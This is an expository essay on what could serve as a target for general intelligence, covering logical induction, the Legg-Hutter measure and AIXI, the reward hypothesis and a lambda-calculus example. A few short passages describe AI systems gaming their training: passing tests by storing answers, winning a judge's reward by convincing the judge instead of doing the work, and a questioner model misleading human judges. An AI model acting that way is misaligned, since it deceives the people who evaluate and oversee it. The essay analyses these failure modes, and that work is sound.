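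Demski did not think this was always a fault, because first-order logic allows such theories. It cannot express that the natural numbers are only 0, 1, 2 and so on, which leaves room for a counterexample beyond all of these. For ordinary arithmetic, though, he wanted to rule out such counterexamples.

The distribution produced by Demski's process can also be badly wrong about ordinary questions, a problem Hahn credits Christiano with noticing. Imagine $10^{100}$ unrelated, numbered statements, and suppose we learn only that exactly 90% of them are true. A sensible forecaster would give each one a probability of 0.9. Demski's process tends to reach statements with short descriptions first, and in effect flips a fair coin for each one. After about $2\times10^{99}$ statements, it has used up its quota of false ones and has to make all the others true. A statement with a short description therefore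 gets a probability of about 0.5, although nothing else distinguishes it from the rest. This assignment is coherent, but it implies confidence that short statements are exceptions to the overall trend, with no evidence that they are.

### Certainty at a price

The obvious fix is to require more than coherence. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that as a reasoner sees more and more of the examples of a general statement, the probability it assigns to the statement should approach 1. Marcus Hutter and colleagues showed in *Probabilities on sentences in an expressive logic* that coherent distributions with this property exist. However, no program can approximate one.

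Demski's argument for this starts with statements of the form "for all $x$", such as Goldbach's conjecture, where a program can check each example. Gaifman's condition gives every true statement of this kind a probability of 1. If a statement of the form "there is an $x$ such that for all $y$…" is true, some particular $x$ makes it true. The claim about that $x$ is a statement of the first kind, so it has a probability of 1. The longer statement follows from it, so coherence gives that a probability of 1 too. If a true statement has "for all $w$" in front of this form, each of its examples has a probability of 1, so by Gaifman's condition the whole statement does as well. Repeating these steps gives a probability of 1 to every truth of arithmetic, however many times "for all" and "there is" alternate, and no computable process can converge on all of those truths.

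A more modest but still useful goal is to require certainty only about true simple general statements. "These axioms never lead to a contradiction" is such a statement, because a program can check proofs one at a time. So for any consistent set of axioms, a system that met this goal would eventually become certain that they never lead to a contradiction.

A distribution is approximable if a program can produce, for each statement $\varphi$, a sequence of estimates $P_1(\varphi), P_2(\varphi),\ldots$ that converges to its probability $P(\varphi)$. At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin proved that any coherent, approximable distribution that assigns probability 1 to every true simple general statement must assign probability 0 to some true statements one level more complex, of the form "for every $k$ there is an $n$".

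A self-referential statement shows why. Arithmetic can describe what programs do, and Kurt Gödel found a way to write statements in it that refer to themselves. With his method we can write a statement $\chi$ that means:

*For every $k$, there is a stage $n$ after $k$ at which $P_n(\chi)$ is below $1/k$.*

Since the estimates settle, $\chi$ is true exactly when $P(\chi)=0$. The rest takes four steps.

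1. Suppose $\chi$ is false. Then for some number $k$, the estimate $P_n(\chi)$ is at least $1/k$ at every stage after $k$, so $P(\chi)$ is above zero.
2. For that $k$, "at every later stage, $P_n(\chi)$ is at least $1/k$" is a true simple general statement, since a program can check each stage. The distribution therefore gives it a probability of 1.
3. That statement implies that $\chi$ is false. By coherence, $P(\chi)=0$, which contradicts step 1.
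4. So $\chi$ must be true, which means that $P(\chi)=0$.

MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced Sawin and Demski's formal write-up, states the conclusion a little differently, saying that some short, true statements get arbitrarily low probabilities. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, the write-up's result requires only a very weak form of coherence.

A probability of zero is a serious mistake because Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising probabilities given new evidence, can never raise it. Demski pointed out that probabilities were used in mathematics in order to fail softly, by being unsure where one lacks a proof, and that a probability of zero is a hard failure. He allowed that some of these failures might be tolerable, since any system that reasons about its own probabilities has to get some self-referential statements wrong.

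He also considered giving up part of coherence. The betting argument assumes that someone eventually settles the bets, but a bet on an unprovable statement may never pay out. A ticket for the statement and a ticket against it might then both be worthless, so their prices need not add up to 1. One proposal at the workshop was to draw only simple general statements at random and leave gaps in the probabilities of more complex ones.

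A builder then has to choose between a system that never fully rules out a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, one that is certain of some falsehoods, and one with gaps in its probabilities. Coherence is underspecified as a target because it can't settle this choice. The first two systems are both coherent, and the third is only partly coherent.

### Logical induction

The most developed reply is logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the betting argument but replaced the bookie who knows every logical truth with opponents who have limited computing power.

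A market runs for an unlimited number of days. Each day, a reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every statement, and this price is the probability it assigns to that statement. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems and publishes them. The traders are computer programs that look at the prices so far and decide what to buy or sell. The number of steps a trader takes to produce its strategy for day $n$ can grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.

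A trader's holdings on a given day have one value for each way of assigning true and false to the statements that is consistent with the theorems published so far. Each share in a true statement counts as $1. A trader *exploits* the market if, over all days, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. The market is a logical inductor if no permitted trader exploits it.

Suppose the reasoner prices "$1+1=2$" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader can lose only what it has spent. From then on, it gains 50 cents with every purchase. This strategy exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep that price.

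Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves, which partly answers Demski's worry about bets that never pay out. Suppose "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is a theorem, but neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$ is provable. A trader buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for $5. At least one of the two statements is true in every case that fits the theorem, so the shares are worth at least $10.

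Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program acting as the reasoner can satisfy this criterion. The program combines more and more traders into one large trader and, each day, finds prices at which that trader makes no trades. Self-reference could also make such prices impossible to find. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any price of 50 cents or more would trade at every price. The definition prevents this by requiring a trader's orders to change gradually with the price, so that at some point between buying and selling it does neither.

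Several good properties follow from this one criterion.

- The price of every statement settles down, and the final prices are coherent. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- A logical inductor can learn a pattern before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, and checking its output on input $n$ takes vastly more than $n$ days. The price of "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" will still be close to $1 by day $n$, for all large enough $n$.
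- If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as $n$ grows. Sensible frequencies of this kind are what Demski's distribution got wrong.
- A statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends up with a price strictly between $0 and $1.

The last property means that logical induction does not satisfy Gaifman's condition. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, the probability a logical inductor assigns to it does not converge to 1, and Demski's distribution also gives it a probability below 1.

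Logical induction is an impressive account of what good reasoning about mathematics could mean. It requires much more than coherence in the limit, which is easy to get for provable statements, since a program can give every statement a probability of 0 and change it to 1 when a proof appears. But logical induction has a serious weakness as a target. For any margin of error, there is a day $N$ after which the prices stay within that margin, but the theorem gives no upper bound on $N$.

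A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if its prices for the first billion days were replaced with random numbers, because any trader can make only a limited profit in a fixed number of days. In a test lasting a billion days, the original could be excellent and the altered version useless, yet both would meet the criterion. Like the Turing test, the criterion is pass or fail and doesn't rank systems. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and has no way of choosing which questions to work on.

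One could use the criterion to rank systems by fixing a set of traders and a number of days, then measuring how much money each system loses. But the ranking would depend on the choice of traders. A trader that specializes in prime numbers might ruin one system and take no money from another, while a trader that specializes in geometry might do the opposite.

### Who chooses the questions?

Christiano ran into the same difficulty when he sketched a way to train a system for consistency. A program P assigns probabilities to statements, and a second program, A, tries to catch it out. A can submit any of four kinds of check:

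- whether $P(\varphi)$ equals $P(\varphi\wedge\psi)+P(\varphi\wedge\neg\psi)$
- whether adding a particular example to a general statement leaves its probability the same, as it should
- whether two obviously equivalent statements get the same probability
- whether a statement that someone has observed to be true gets a probability of 1

P receives a penalty that grows with the distance between its answers and the nearest consistent ones, and A receives a reward of the same size. If P passed every possible check, its probabilities would be fully coherent and would fit all the observations.

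These checks can test more than they appear to. A can force P to get a long calculation right by going through it one step at a time. A can also use mathematical induction, although it isn't part of any of the four checks. Suppose P assigns a probability near 1 to a property holding for 0, and to the rule that if it holds for one number it holds for the next, but a much lower probability to it holding for 1,000,000. By repeatedly halving the range, A can find two neighbouring numbers where P's probabilities conflict with the rule in only about 20 questions. If P's probabilities fall gradually across the range, this conflict may be tiny, though Christiano thought a cleverer questioner could limit the problem.

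The scheme was preliminary, and Christiano pointed out a gap in it. P will always have some inconsistencies and A will always find some of them, so the training never finishes. It can only make P consistent on the kinds of questions that A tends to ask. If we care about whether a bridge design is safe, making P consistent about chess openings is little help. Christiano considered rewarding A for questions that correlate, by P's own estimates, with the one we care about. He saw no principled reason why that should work, and judged the scheme useless unless someone solved the problem.

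He also considered letting people judge whether P's answers fit together, which would allow checks on any question that people understand. But partial inconsistencies outside logic are hard to weigh, and a powerful A would have a reason to mislead the judges. Even with honest judges, someone would still have to decide which questions are worth asking, which depends on what the answers are for.

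## Can usefulness for reaching goals be the target?

If we judge systems by usefulness, our verdict on an answer depends on what the answer is for. In the weather example, it depended on the price of concrete. A target for *general* intelligence can't depend on one firm's costs, so it has to combine many goals into one score.

Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known way to do this in *Universal Intelligence*. They started from an informal definition, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and expressed each part mathematically.

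### The Legg-Hutter measure

At each step, an agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The reward conveys the goal without words, much as a trainer uses treats to show a dog what to do. A chess environment could give a reward for checkmate, and a maze could give one for reaching the exit.

The score of an agent $\pi$ is

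$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after everything that has happened so far. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that $\pi$ earns in $\mu$ on average.
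- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so each extra bit in its shortest description halves its weight.

Legg and Hutter limit total reward to address how early rewards should be weighed against later ones. Suppose a hasty agent earns 0.9 per turn from the start, while a patient one explores for 80 turns at 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns they have 90 and 36, but after 1,000 turns they have 900 and 936. Which agent is better depends on how much we value later rewards. In Legg and Hutter's definition, this depends on how each environment spreads out its rewards. Each can give at most 1 in total, so an environment that goes on forever must give less and less.

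Here is a small example with three environments instead of infinitely many. Each has a left button and a right button and lasts for ten presses.

- In Left, every press of the left button pays 0.1.
- In Right, every press of the right button pays 0.1.
- In Trap, the first press pays nothing. After that, every press of the left button pays 0.1, but a single press of the right button at any time ends all payment for good.

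One agent, Repeater, always presses the left button. Another, Switcher, starts with left, then presses the same button again if it gave a reward and changes buttons if it didn't.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Repeater earns | Switcher earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 bits | 8/32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right | 3 bits | 4/32 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Trap | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.9 | 0 |

Repeater scores $(8\times1+4\times0+1\times0.9)/32\approx0.28$ and Switcher scores $(8\times1+4\times0.9+1\times0)/32\approx0.36$. It seems right that Switcher scores higher, since it learns from what happens, whereas Repeater does well in Trap only because it never tries anything else.

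Legg and Hutter give a similar case. A questioner points at a series of $10 notes and gives you each one if you say "yes", but he will shoot you if you say "yes" to the 13th. Anyone who has spotted the pattern says "yes" and dies, while someone not intelligent enough to spot it might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck", and they give simple environments more weight so that agents who learn sensibly from experience do better on average.

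The measure also ranks some familiar programs sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A program that just keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher, because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is Hutter's AIXI. On each turn, it does three things:

1. It weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. This is Solomonoff induction with actions added.
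2. For every possible way of acting from now on, it works out the average future reward across these environments.
3. It takes the action that starts the best of these plans.

The formula for $\Upsilon$ is a weighted average of reward across environments, so an agent that maximizes this average gets the top score by definition.

With only our three environments, an agent built this way, which we can call Tester, would press left twice. If neither press earned a reward, the environment would have to be Right, and Tester would press right from then on. It earns 1.0 in Left, 0.8 in Right and 0.9 in Trap, and scores about 0.38. Because of its second press of left, it earns 0.1 less than Switcher in Right but 0.9 more in Trap. Right has only four times the weight of Trap, so the second press raises the overall score.

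AIXI is general because its design doesn't refer to any particular goal. We can connect it to an environment that rewards winning at chess or one that rewards proving theorems, and it will learn from experience which actions lead to reward.

No program can compute AIXI's choices, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that programs can get as close to its score as we like, provided later rewards count for less and less. A program could store AIXI's actions for enough early turns in an enormous table and do anything after that. Many people would hesitate to call a table intelligent, but this doesn't trouble Legg and Hutter, because their measure concerns only how well an agent performs, not how it works inside.

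### Changing the weights

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose that on a different machine, the shortest program for Trap is 3 bits long and the shortest for Right is 5. Trap and Right then swap weights, and the agents swap scores. Repeater now gets 0.36 and Switcher 0.28, although neither agent has changed.

Tester still comes first, with 0.39. This fits Legg and Hutter's expectation that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They acknowledged that switching could change how agents rank, and that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a broader family of measures, in which any non-negative weights can replace $2^{-K(\mu)}$. In this family, Switcher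 beats Repeater exactly when Right has more weight than Trap.

Leike and Hutter showed that the problem affects even AIXI. In pure prediction, a bad reference machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because new data keep correcting the predictions. But an agent's actions affect which data it sees. If it wrongly believes that the right button is deadly, it never presses the button, so it never gets the data that would correct the belief.

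Leike and Hutter turned this into a theorem. For any computable policy, such as "always press left", and any small number $\varepsilon$, there is a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but once the agent departs from it, the agent is in "hell" and never gets any reward again. While the agent conforms, it sees exactly what it would see if there were no hell, so no evidence can reduce the weight of this environment, which stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. The expected reward for departing from the policy is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, and AIXI conforms as long as the expected reward for conforming is more than $\varepsilon$.

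If $\varepsilon=0.01$, the threat keeps 99% of the weight, and AIXI follows the policy unless it expects less than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets only every third one right, AIXI will do worse than random guessing.

Requiring that such machines can imitate an ordinary one using only a short interpreter would not exclude them, because for $\varepsilon=0.01$ an interpreter of 7 bits is enough. We could also require the ordinary machine to have a short interpreter for the suspicious one, but then someone has to decide which machine is ordinary.

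Another of Leike and Hutter's machines makes every policy equally good for an agent with a limited lifetime. It reads a string of random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before they take effect. Pressing left then has the same results as pressing right, averaged over all possible strings.

The score is just as easy to rig. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. We can also choose a machine that gives any particular version of AIXI a score of nearly zero. We only have to find its first action and give nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to full reward forever.

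### Comparing agents without weights

Pareto optimality seems to avoid the problem. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In our example, Repeater is not Pareto optimal, because Tester does as well in Left and Trap and better in Right.

However, every policy is Pareto optimal in the set of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove this by building an environment that favours whichever policy is being challenged. Tester and Repeater first differ on the third press, after two presses of left have earned no reward. To favour Repeater, we add an environment that gives no reward for the first two presses, then full reward forever if the third press is left and none if it is right. Repeater earns more than Tester there. The same method works for any policy against any rival, and Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric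 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the result to policies that act partly at random. Pareto optimality therefore gives a builder no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that never learns.

A more demanding standard does avoid the choice of machine. It requires an agent's average performance to approach the best still possible from wherever the agent has ended up. The agent BayesExp meets this standard by exploring a great deal, including by taking actions that, by its own estimate, will probably greatly reduce its reward. But an agent can also meet the standard by pressing right in Trap, because no action earns a reward after that and every action is therefore optimal.

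Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their bad machines are contrived, but nobody has a neutral rule for excluding them. One attempt looked for a natural balance among universal computers, based on how easily they imitate one another, and found that none exists. The measure is a target only once someone has chosen a reference machine, which in effect means choosing which environments matter.

Even then, it would not be a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A tester could estimate an agent's score by running the agent in a sample of randomly generated environments.

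### Software, bodies and scores

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, sees the dependence on a reference machine as part of a larger mistake, which is to treat a software mind as separate from its hardware. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he calls this "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that mind and body were distinct substances. He writes $f_1$ for the software, $f_2$ for the machine that interprets it and $f_3$ for the world in which it succeeds or fails, so the software's success is $f_3(f_2(f_1))$. Since a change to $f_2$ can change this result, he argues that a score for the software alone is subjective.

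We can see his point by swapping the wires behind the two buttons. Repeater's code stays the same, but it now presses right every time. With the original weights, its score falls from 0.28 to 0.13.

This is a good objection to scoring a piece of code, but it's less clear that it applies to the Legg-Hutter measure. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a rule that turns histories into actions, and allow it to be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. Whatever runs the software is already part of the agent, so the rewired Repeater is a different agent and should get a different score. Their reference machine only sets the weights, and the agent doesn't have to run on it. Bennett's $f_2$ doesn't clearly separate the reference machine from the machine that runs the agent, though he admits to abusing notation. The measure is still subjective, because its weights depend on the choice of reference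 machine.

Bennett's alternative describes body, environment and goal together. A body can be in only a finite number of configurations, which fix a vocabulary for describing what it can sense and do. A task consists of inputs and the outputs that count as correct. To learn a task, a system looks for a rule that fits the examples it has seen. Bennett favours the *weakest* such rule, the one that rules out the fewest possibilities, whereas Solomonoff induction favours the shortest. He reports in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) that in experiments on binary arithmetic, choosing weak rules improved the generalization rate by 110–500% over choosing short ones.

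Bennett also proposes calling system A more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes and some others. *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022) treats each decision as either good enough or not, so we need a threshold. If earning 0.8 is good enough, Tester completes all three of our tasks and ranks above the other two agents. But Repeater completes Trap and fails Right, while Switcher does the opposite, so we can't rank those two against each other this way.

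To show that weak rules are best, Bennett counts tasks and treats them all as equally likely, because unequal probabilities would mean that the environment favors some goals over others. But equal weighting still affects which goals count most, because the list of tasks depends on the vocabulary. A body with a finer sense of touch has more tasks involving touch, so equal weighting would make touch more important.

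### Whose goals count?

Goertzel makes the choice of weights explicit. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) aims at the kind of intelligence that humans and practical AI systems have, which combines some generality with some specialization. His "pragmatic general intelligence" is an agent's average performance on goals and environments drawn from distributions that someone has chosen. Leaving out his treatment of time, it is

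$$\sum_{\mu,\,g}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g)\,V_{\mu,g}^\pi,$$

where $\nu(\mu)$ is the probability of environment $\mu$, $\gamma(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, and $V_{\mu,g}^\pi$ is how well the agent does at that goal in that environment.

A second version, which Goertzel restates in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), also adjusts for how much computation a system uses on each goal. If Tester needs twice as much computation as Switcher, Switcher ranks higher.

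Legg and Hutter rejected this kind of adjustment. They pointed out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Dividing by effort also favours agents that do very little with very little effort. Repeater doesn't have to remember or calculate anything, so it could easily get the highest score.

A fixed budget avoids this while still taking resource use into account. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines generality as average performance on a stated distribution of tasks within a stated budget, and argues that "general" has no stable meaning unless the budget is given. As an alternative to the average, it offers the level that a system reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks. The two measures can rank agents differently. If our three environments are equally likely, Switcher averages 0.63, slightly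 more than an agent that earns 0.6 in each. But Switcher earns nothing in Trap, so anyone who needs reliability would choose the other agent.

I expect a hospital and a warehouse would choose different distributions, so they could rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Definitions of AGI based on economically valuable work in effect use prices to set the weights.

Perhaps a builder can avoid listing abilities and goals by relying on reward. In 2021, David Silver and colleagues proposed the "reward is enough" hypothesis, that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving to maximize reward. If they are right, a sufficiently demanding reward might produce perception, memory and language without anyone specifying them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) replied in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that researchers still need to find out whether reward can produce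 the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour. A simpler problem with using the hypothesis as a target is that it doesn't specify the reward, and Repeater maximizes reward perfectly in an environment that rewards pressing left.

### What a reward can express

An older claim concerns the goals themselves. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories and over gambles between them. Those preferences must satisfy five axioms:

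- Completeness: for any two options, we prefer one or are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if we like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, we like A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if we prefer A to B, we still do when both are mixed, at the same odds, with a third option.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in our preferences, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
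- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: if the same experience $t$ comes before two different futures, it multiplies the strength of our preference between them by a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1.

Without the last axiom, we can still give every history $h$ a utility $u(h)$, a number that measures how much we like it. We could use the change in utility at each step as the reward, but computing it might require remembering everything that had happened. The last axiom lets the reward $r(t)$ depend only on the latest experience:

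$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ means experience $t$ followed by history $h$. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward exists exactly when all five axioms hold.

Some reasonable goals violate the independence axiom. For example, a self-driving taxi might have to earn as much as it can while keeping its average safety margin at zero or above. Plan A earns $20 with a margin of 0, and plan B earns $100 with a margin of −1, so we prefer A. Plan C is to stay parked, which earns nothing and has a margin of +3. If a coin flip decides between A and C, the taxi earns $10 on average with an average margin of 1.5. If it decides between B and C, the taxi earns $50 on average with an average margin of 1. Both gambles meet the safety requirement, so we now prefer the one with B. No single reward can reproduce these preferences, because adding the same chance of C to both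 plans can't reverse which has the higher expected reward.

Other goals need memory. Suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn, and we want it to use a different hand in each. Let $b_L$ and $b_R$ be the rewards for using the left and right hand in the second room.

1. Left then right is acceptable, but left then left is not, so $b_R>b_L$.
2. Right then left is acceptable, but right then right is not, so $b_L>b_R$.

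These requirements contradict each other, so no reward based only on the current room and hand will work. We can repair this case fairly easily by adding the hand used in the previous room to the robot's description of its situation.

A single reward also forces a ranking of any two outcomes, even if the ranking is a tie. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up any goal that involves incomparable or incommensurable values. Someone who thinks justice and mercy have no common scale would have to invent one before writing the reward.

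Adding up scores for different goals creates a further difficulty. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, emphasize that the numbers in a reward function have meaning only through the preferences they express. A reward of 0.1 per press and a reward of 0.01 per press express the same goal. But suppose the reward for Right is 0.01 per press instead of 0.1. With the original weights, Switcher's total falls from 0.36 to 0.26, below Repeater's 0.28. The ranking reverses even though the goals and the agents' behavior are unchanged.

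We could scale every environment so that the best possible total is 1. This is a sensible convention, but unless someone adjusted the weights, it would give complete success at pressing buttons the same value as complete success at curing a disease.

### Rewards that a program can check

Developers of language models now combine prediction with usefulness. After training a model to predict text, they train it with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model makes many attempts, the program rewards those that succeed, and training makes similar attempts more likely.

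The checker can correct a fault that comes from predicting text. Suppose 60% of the written solutions to a puzzle contain the same mistake. A model would minimize its log loss on those solutions by giving the mistake a probability of 60%, and its loss would be higher if it always gave the right answer. A checker with access to the answer rewards only correct solutions.

A checker is still a proxy. If a programming task has three tests, a program can pass them all by recognizing the three inputs and returning stored answers. The mix of tasks also determines how much each kind counts, so training on many maths problems and few legal ones gives maths more weight, whether or not anyone intended it.

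Many tasks have no such checker. A program can't easily tell whether advice to a grieving friend was kind or whether a research question was worth asking. A developer can ask people to judge the results, or train another model to imitate their judgments. But as Bennett points out, a person who decides whether an AI has served its purpose is part of the AI's environment. The reward then depends on what the judge notices and believes, so a system can earn it by doing the job well or by convincing the judge that it has.

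## How do prediction, consistency and usefulness come apart in the lambda calculus?

Prediction, consistency and usefulness give different answers about weather forecasts and planetary orbits, but some or perhaps all of that difference could be due to missing facts. The lambda calculus is a good place to check, because it has essentially one rule, no randomness and nothing to measure. Alonzo Church developed it in the 1930s as a formal system in which everything is a function and computing means substituting inputs into functions. It is general enough that every computer program can be translated into it. Even so, its rule doesn't settle what a reasoner with limited time should believe about the calculus.

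### Functions and nothing else

An expression in the calculus is called a term, and there are three kinds:

- a variable, such as $x$
- a function, $\lambda x.M$, which takes an input $x$ and returns the term $M$
- an application, $M\,N$, which gives the input $N$ to the function $M$

Computing proceeds by a single kind of step:

$$(\lambda x.M)\,N\;\to\;M\text{ with }N\text{ in place of }x.$$

For example, $(\lambda x.x)\,y$ becomes $y$, and $(\lambda x.x\,x)\,y$ becomes $y\,y$. If two different variables share a name, we rename one first so they don't get mixed up.

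A function takes only one input, but it can return another function that takes the next. This is enough to define the two truth values:

$$\text{TRUE}=\lambda x.\lambda y.x\qquad\text{FALSE}=\lambda x.\lambda y.y$$

TRUE takes two inputs and returns the first, and FALSE returns the second. For example, $\text{TRUE}\;a\;b$ becomes $(\lambda y.a)\,b$, which becomes $a$. So a truth value works as an "if" instruction that selects one of two options. NOT is $\lambda b.\,b\;\text{FALSE}\;\text{TRUE}$, since a true $b$ selects FALSE and a false $b$ selects TRUE.

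Numbers are functions too. The number 2 is $\lambda f.\lambda x.f(f\,x)$, which means "do $f$ twice", and 3 means "do $f$ three times". So $2\;\text{NOT}\;\text{TRUE}$ negates TRUE twice and gives TRUE. Applying a number $n$ to a number $m$ gives the power $m^n$. For example, $2\;3$ is 9, because $2\;3\;f$ becomes $3\,(3\,f)$, which does $f$ nine times.

A term that allows no further step is in normal form, and a term has a normal form if some series of steps leads to one. The normal form is the result of the computation. TRUE, FALSE and the numbers are all in normal form.

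### Computations that never finish

Some terms have no result. The best-known is called Omega:

$$\Omega=(\lambda x.x\,x)(\lambda x.x\,x)$$

The function on the left applies its input to itself. Its input is a copy of the same function, so the step produces $(\lambda x.x\,x)(\lambda x.x\,x)$ again. No other step is possible, so the computation never ends.

The order in which we take steps can determine whether we reach an answer. In $\text{TRUE}\;y\;\Omega$, applying TRUE discards $\Omega$ and leaves $y$, but if we keep reducing $\Omega$ instead, we never finish. Always taking the leftmost available step reaches the normal form whenever there is one.

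Church and J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936 that if a term leads to two different terms by different routes, further steps can lead from both to the same term. A term therefore has at most one normal form, so two people who take the steps in different orders can never reach different results.

Two terms are interconvertible if we can get from one to the other by steps each taken forwards or backwards. The theorem implies that interconvertible terms either share a normal form or both lack one. TRUE and FALSE are different normal forms, so they are not interconvertible.

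No program can decide for every term whether it has a normal form. Suppose a program H could. Then we could write a program D that takes the description of a function and uses H to check whether that function halts when given its own description. D loops if H returns yes and halts if H returns no. Given its own description, D would halt exactly if it didn't halt, so H can't exist.

If a term halts, we can always confirm that by running it. To show that a term never halts, we need an argument about that particular term, such as the one above for $\Omega$.

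Even when a term provably halts, its normal form can be too large to write out. Applying 2 to itself gives $2\;2=4$, then $2\;2\;2=16$ and $2\;2\;2\;2=65{,}536$. Five 2s give $2^{65{,}536}$, a number with 19,729 digits. Its normal form contains one $f$ for each unit, so it has far more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe.

So a reasoner who knows the rule perfectly still has to guess, and we can ask what makes one set of guesses better than another.

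### An accurate forecaster that contradicts itself

Suppose a builder makes a large collection of pairs of interconvertible lambda terms. In 70% of the pairs both terms have normal forms, and in the rest neither does. The builder knows which pairs have normal forms because of how she made them. She shows the terms one at a time to a neural network, which estimates the probability that each has a normal form.

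The network bases its probabilities on how a term looks. It gives $y$ a probability of 0.9 but $\text{TRUE}\;y\;\Omega$ only 0.7, because the second term contains a loop. It gives $\Omega$ 0.1 and $\text{FALSE}\;y\;\Omega$ 0.3. Suppose it gives these same four probabilities throughout the collection. A second forecaster has learned only the overall rate and gives every term 0.7.

| | Network | Network, averaged within pairs | Constant |
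|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that halt | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| Pairs that never halt | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
| Average Brier score | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Average log loss, in bits | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.88 |

The network's average Brier penalty is $(0.1^2+0.3^2)/2=0.05$ on a halting pair and the same on the other pairs. The constant forecaster's average penalty is $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$.

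The network is incoherent on every pair because it gives two logically equivalent statements different probabilities, although a step or two of computation would show that they are equivalent. The constant forecaster has learned almost nothing, but it always gives interconvertible terms equal probability, which the network fails to do despite having learned a great deal. Full coherence would also require a probability of 1 for every term that halts, since a finished run proves that the term halts.

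By the accuracy theorem, some coherent forecast must score better than the network's incoherent one. Averaging the network's forecasts within each pair produces such a forecast and lowers the score from 0.05 to 0.04. The difference of 0.01 is the squared distance of each forecast from its pair's average, and it is small compared with the 0.16 that separates the network from the constant forecaster.

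The builder can do the averaging because she knows the pairs. A system given arbitrary terms has to work out which are interconvertible, and no program can do that in general. For any computation, we can write a term $P$ that runs it and then returns TRUE. $P$ is interconvertible with TRUE exactly when the computation halts, so a program that could always tell whether two terms are interconvertible would solve the halting problem.

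A system could instead run each term for a thousand steps, note which terms meet along the way, and average their forecasts. That would remove the contradictions in this example, where the terms are only a step or two apart, but it would miss terms that meet only after a billion steps. The same thousand steps would also show that many terms halt, so the system could raise its forecasts for those terms straight to 1. A builder who cares about accuracy might well prefer to spend the computing time on finding terms that halt.

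So far the builder has known the right answers. If she takes terms from elsewhere and doesn't know the answers, she might run each term for a million steps and count those still running as having no normal form. But then she is scoring forecasts of whether a term halts within a million steps, not whether it has a normal form. She would penalize a forecaster for correctly saying that five 2s in a row have a normal form, because that term takes more than a million steps to reach it. She could leave out the unfinished terms instead, but then a forecaster that always said "halts" would get a perfect score.

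### Two theories of Omega

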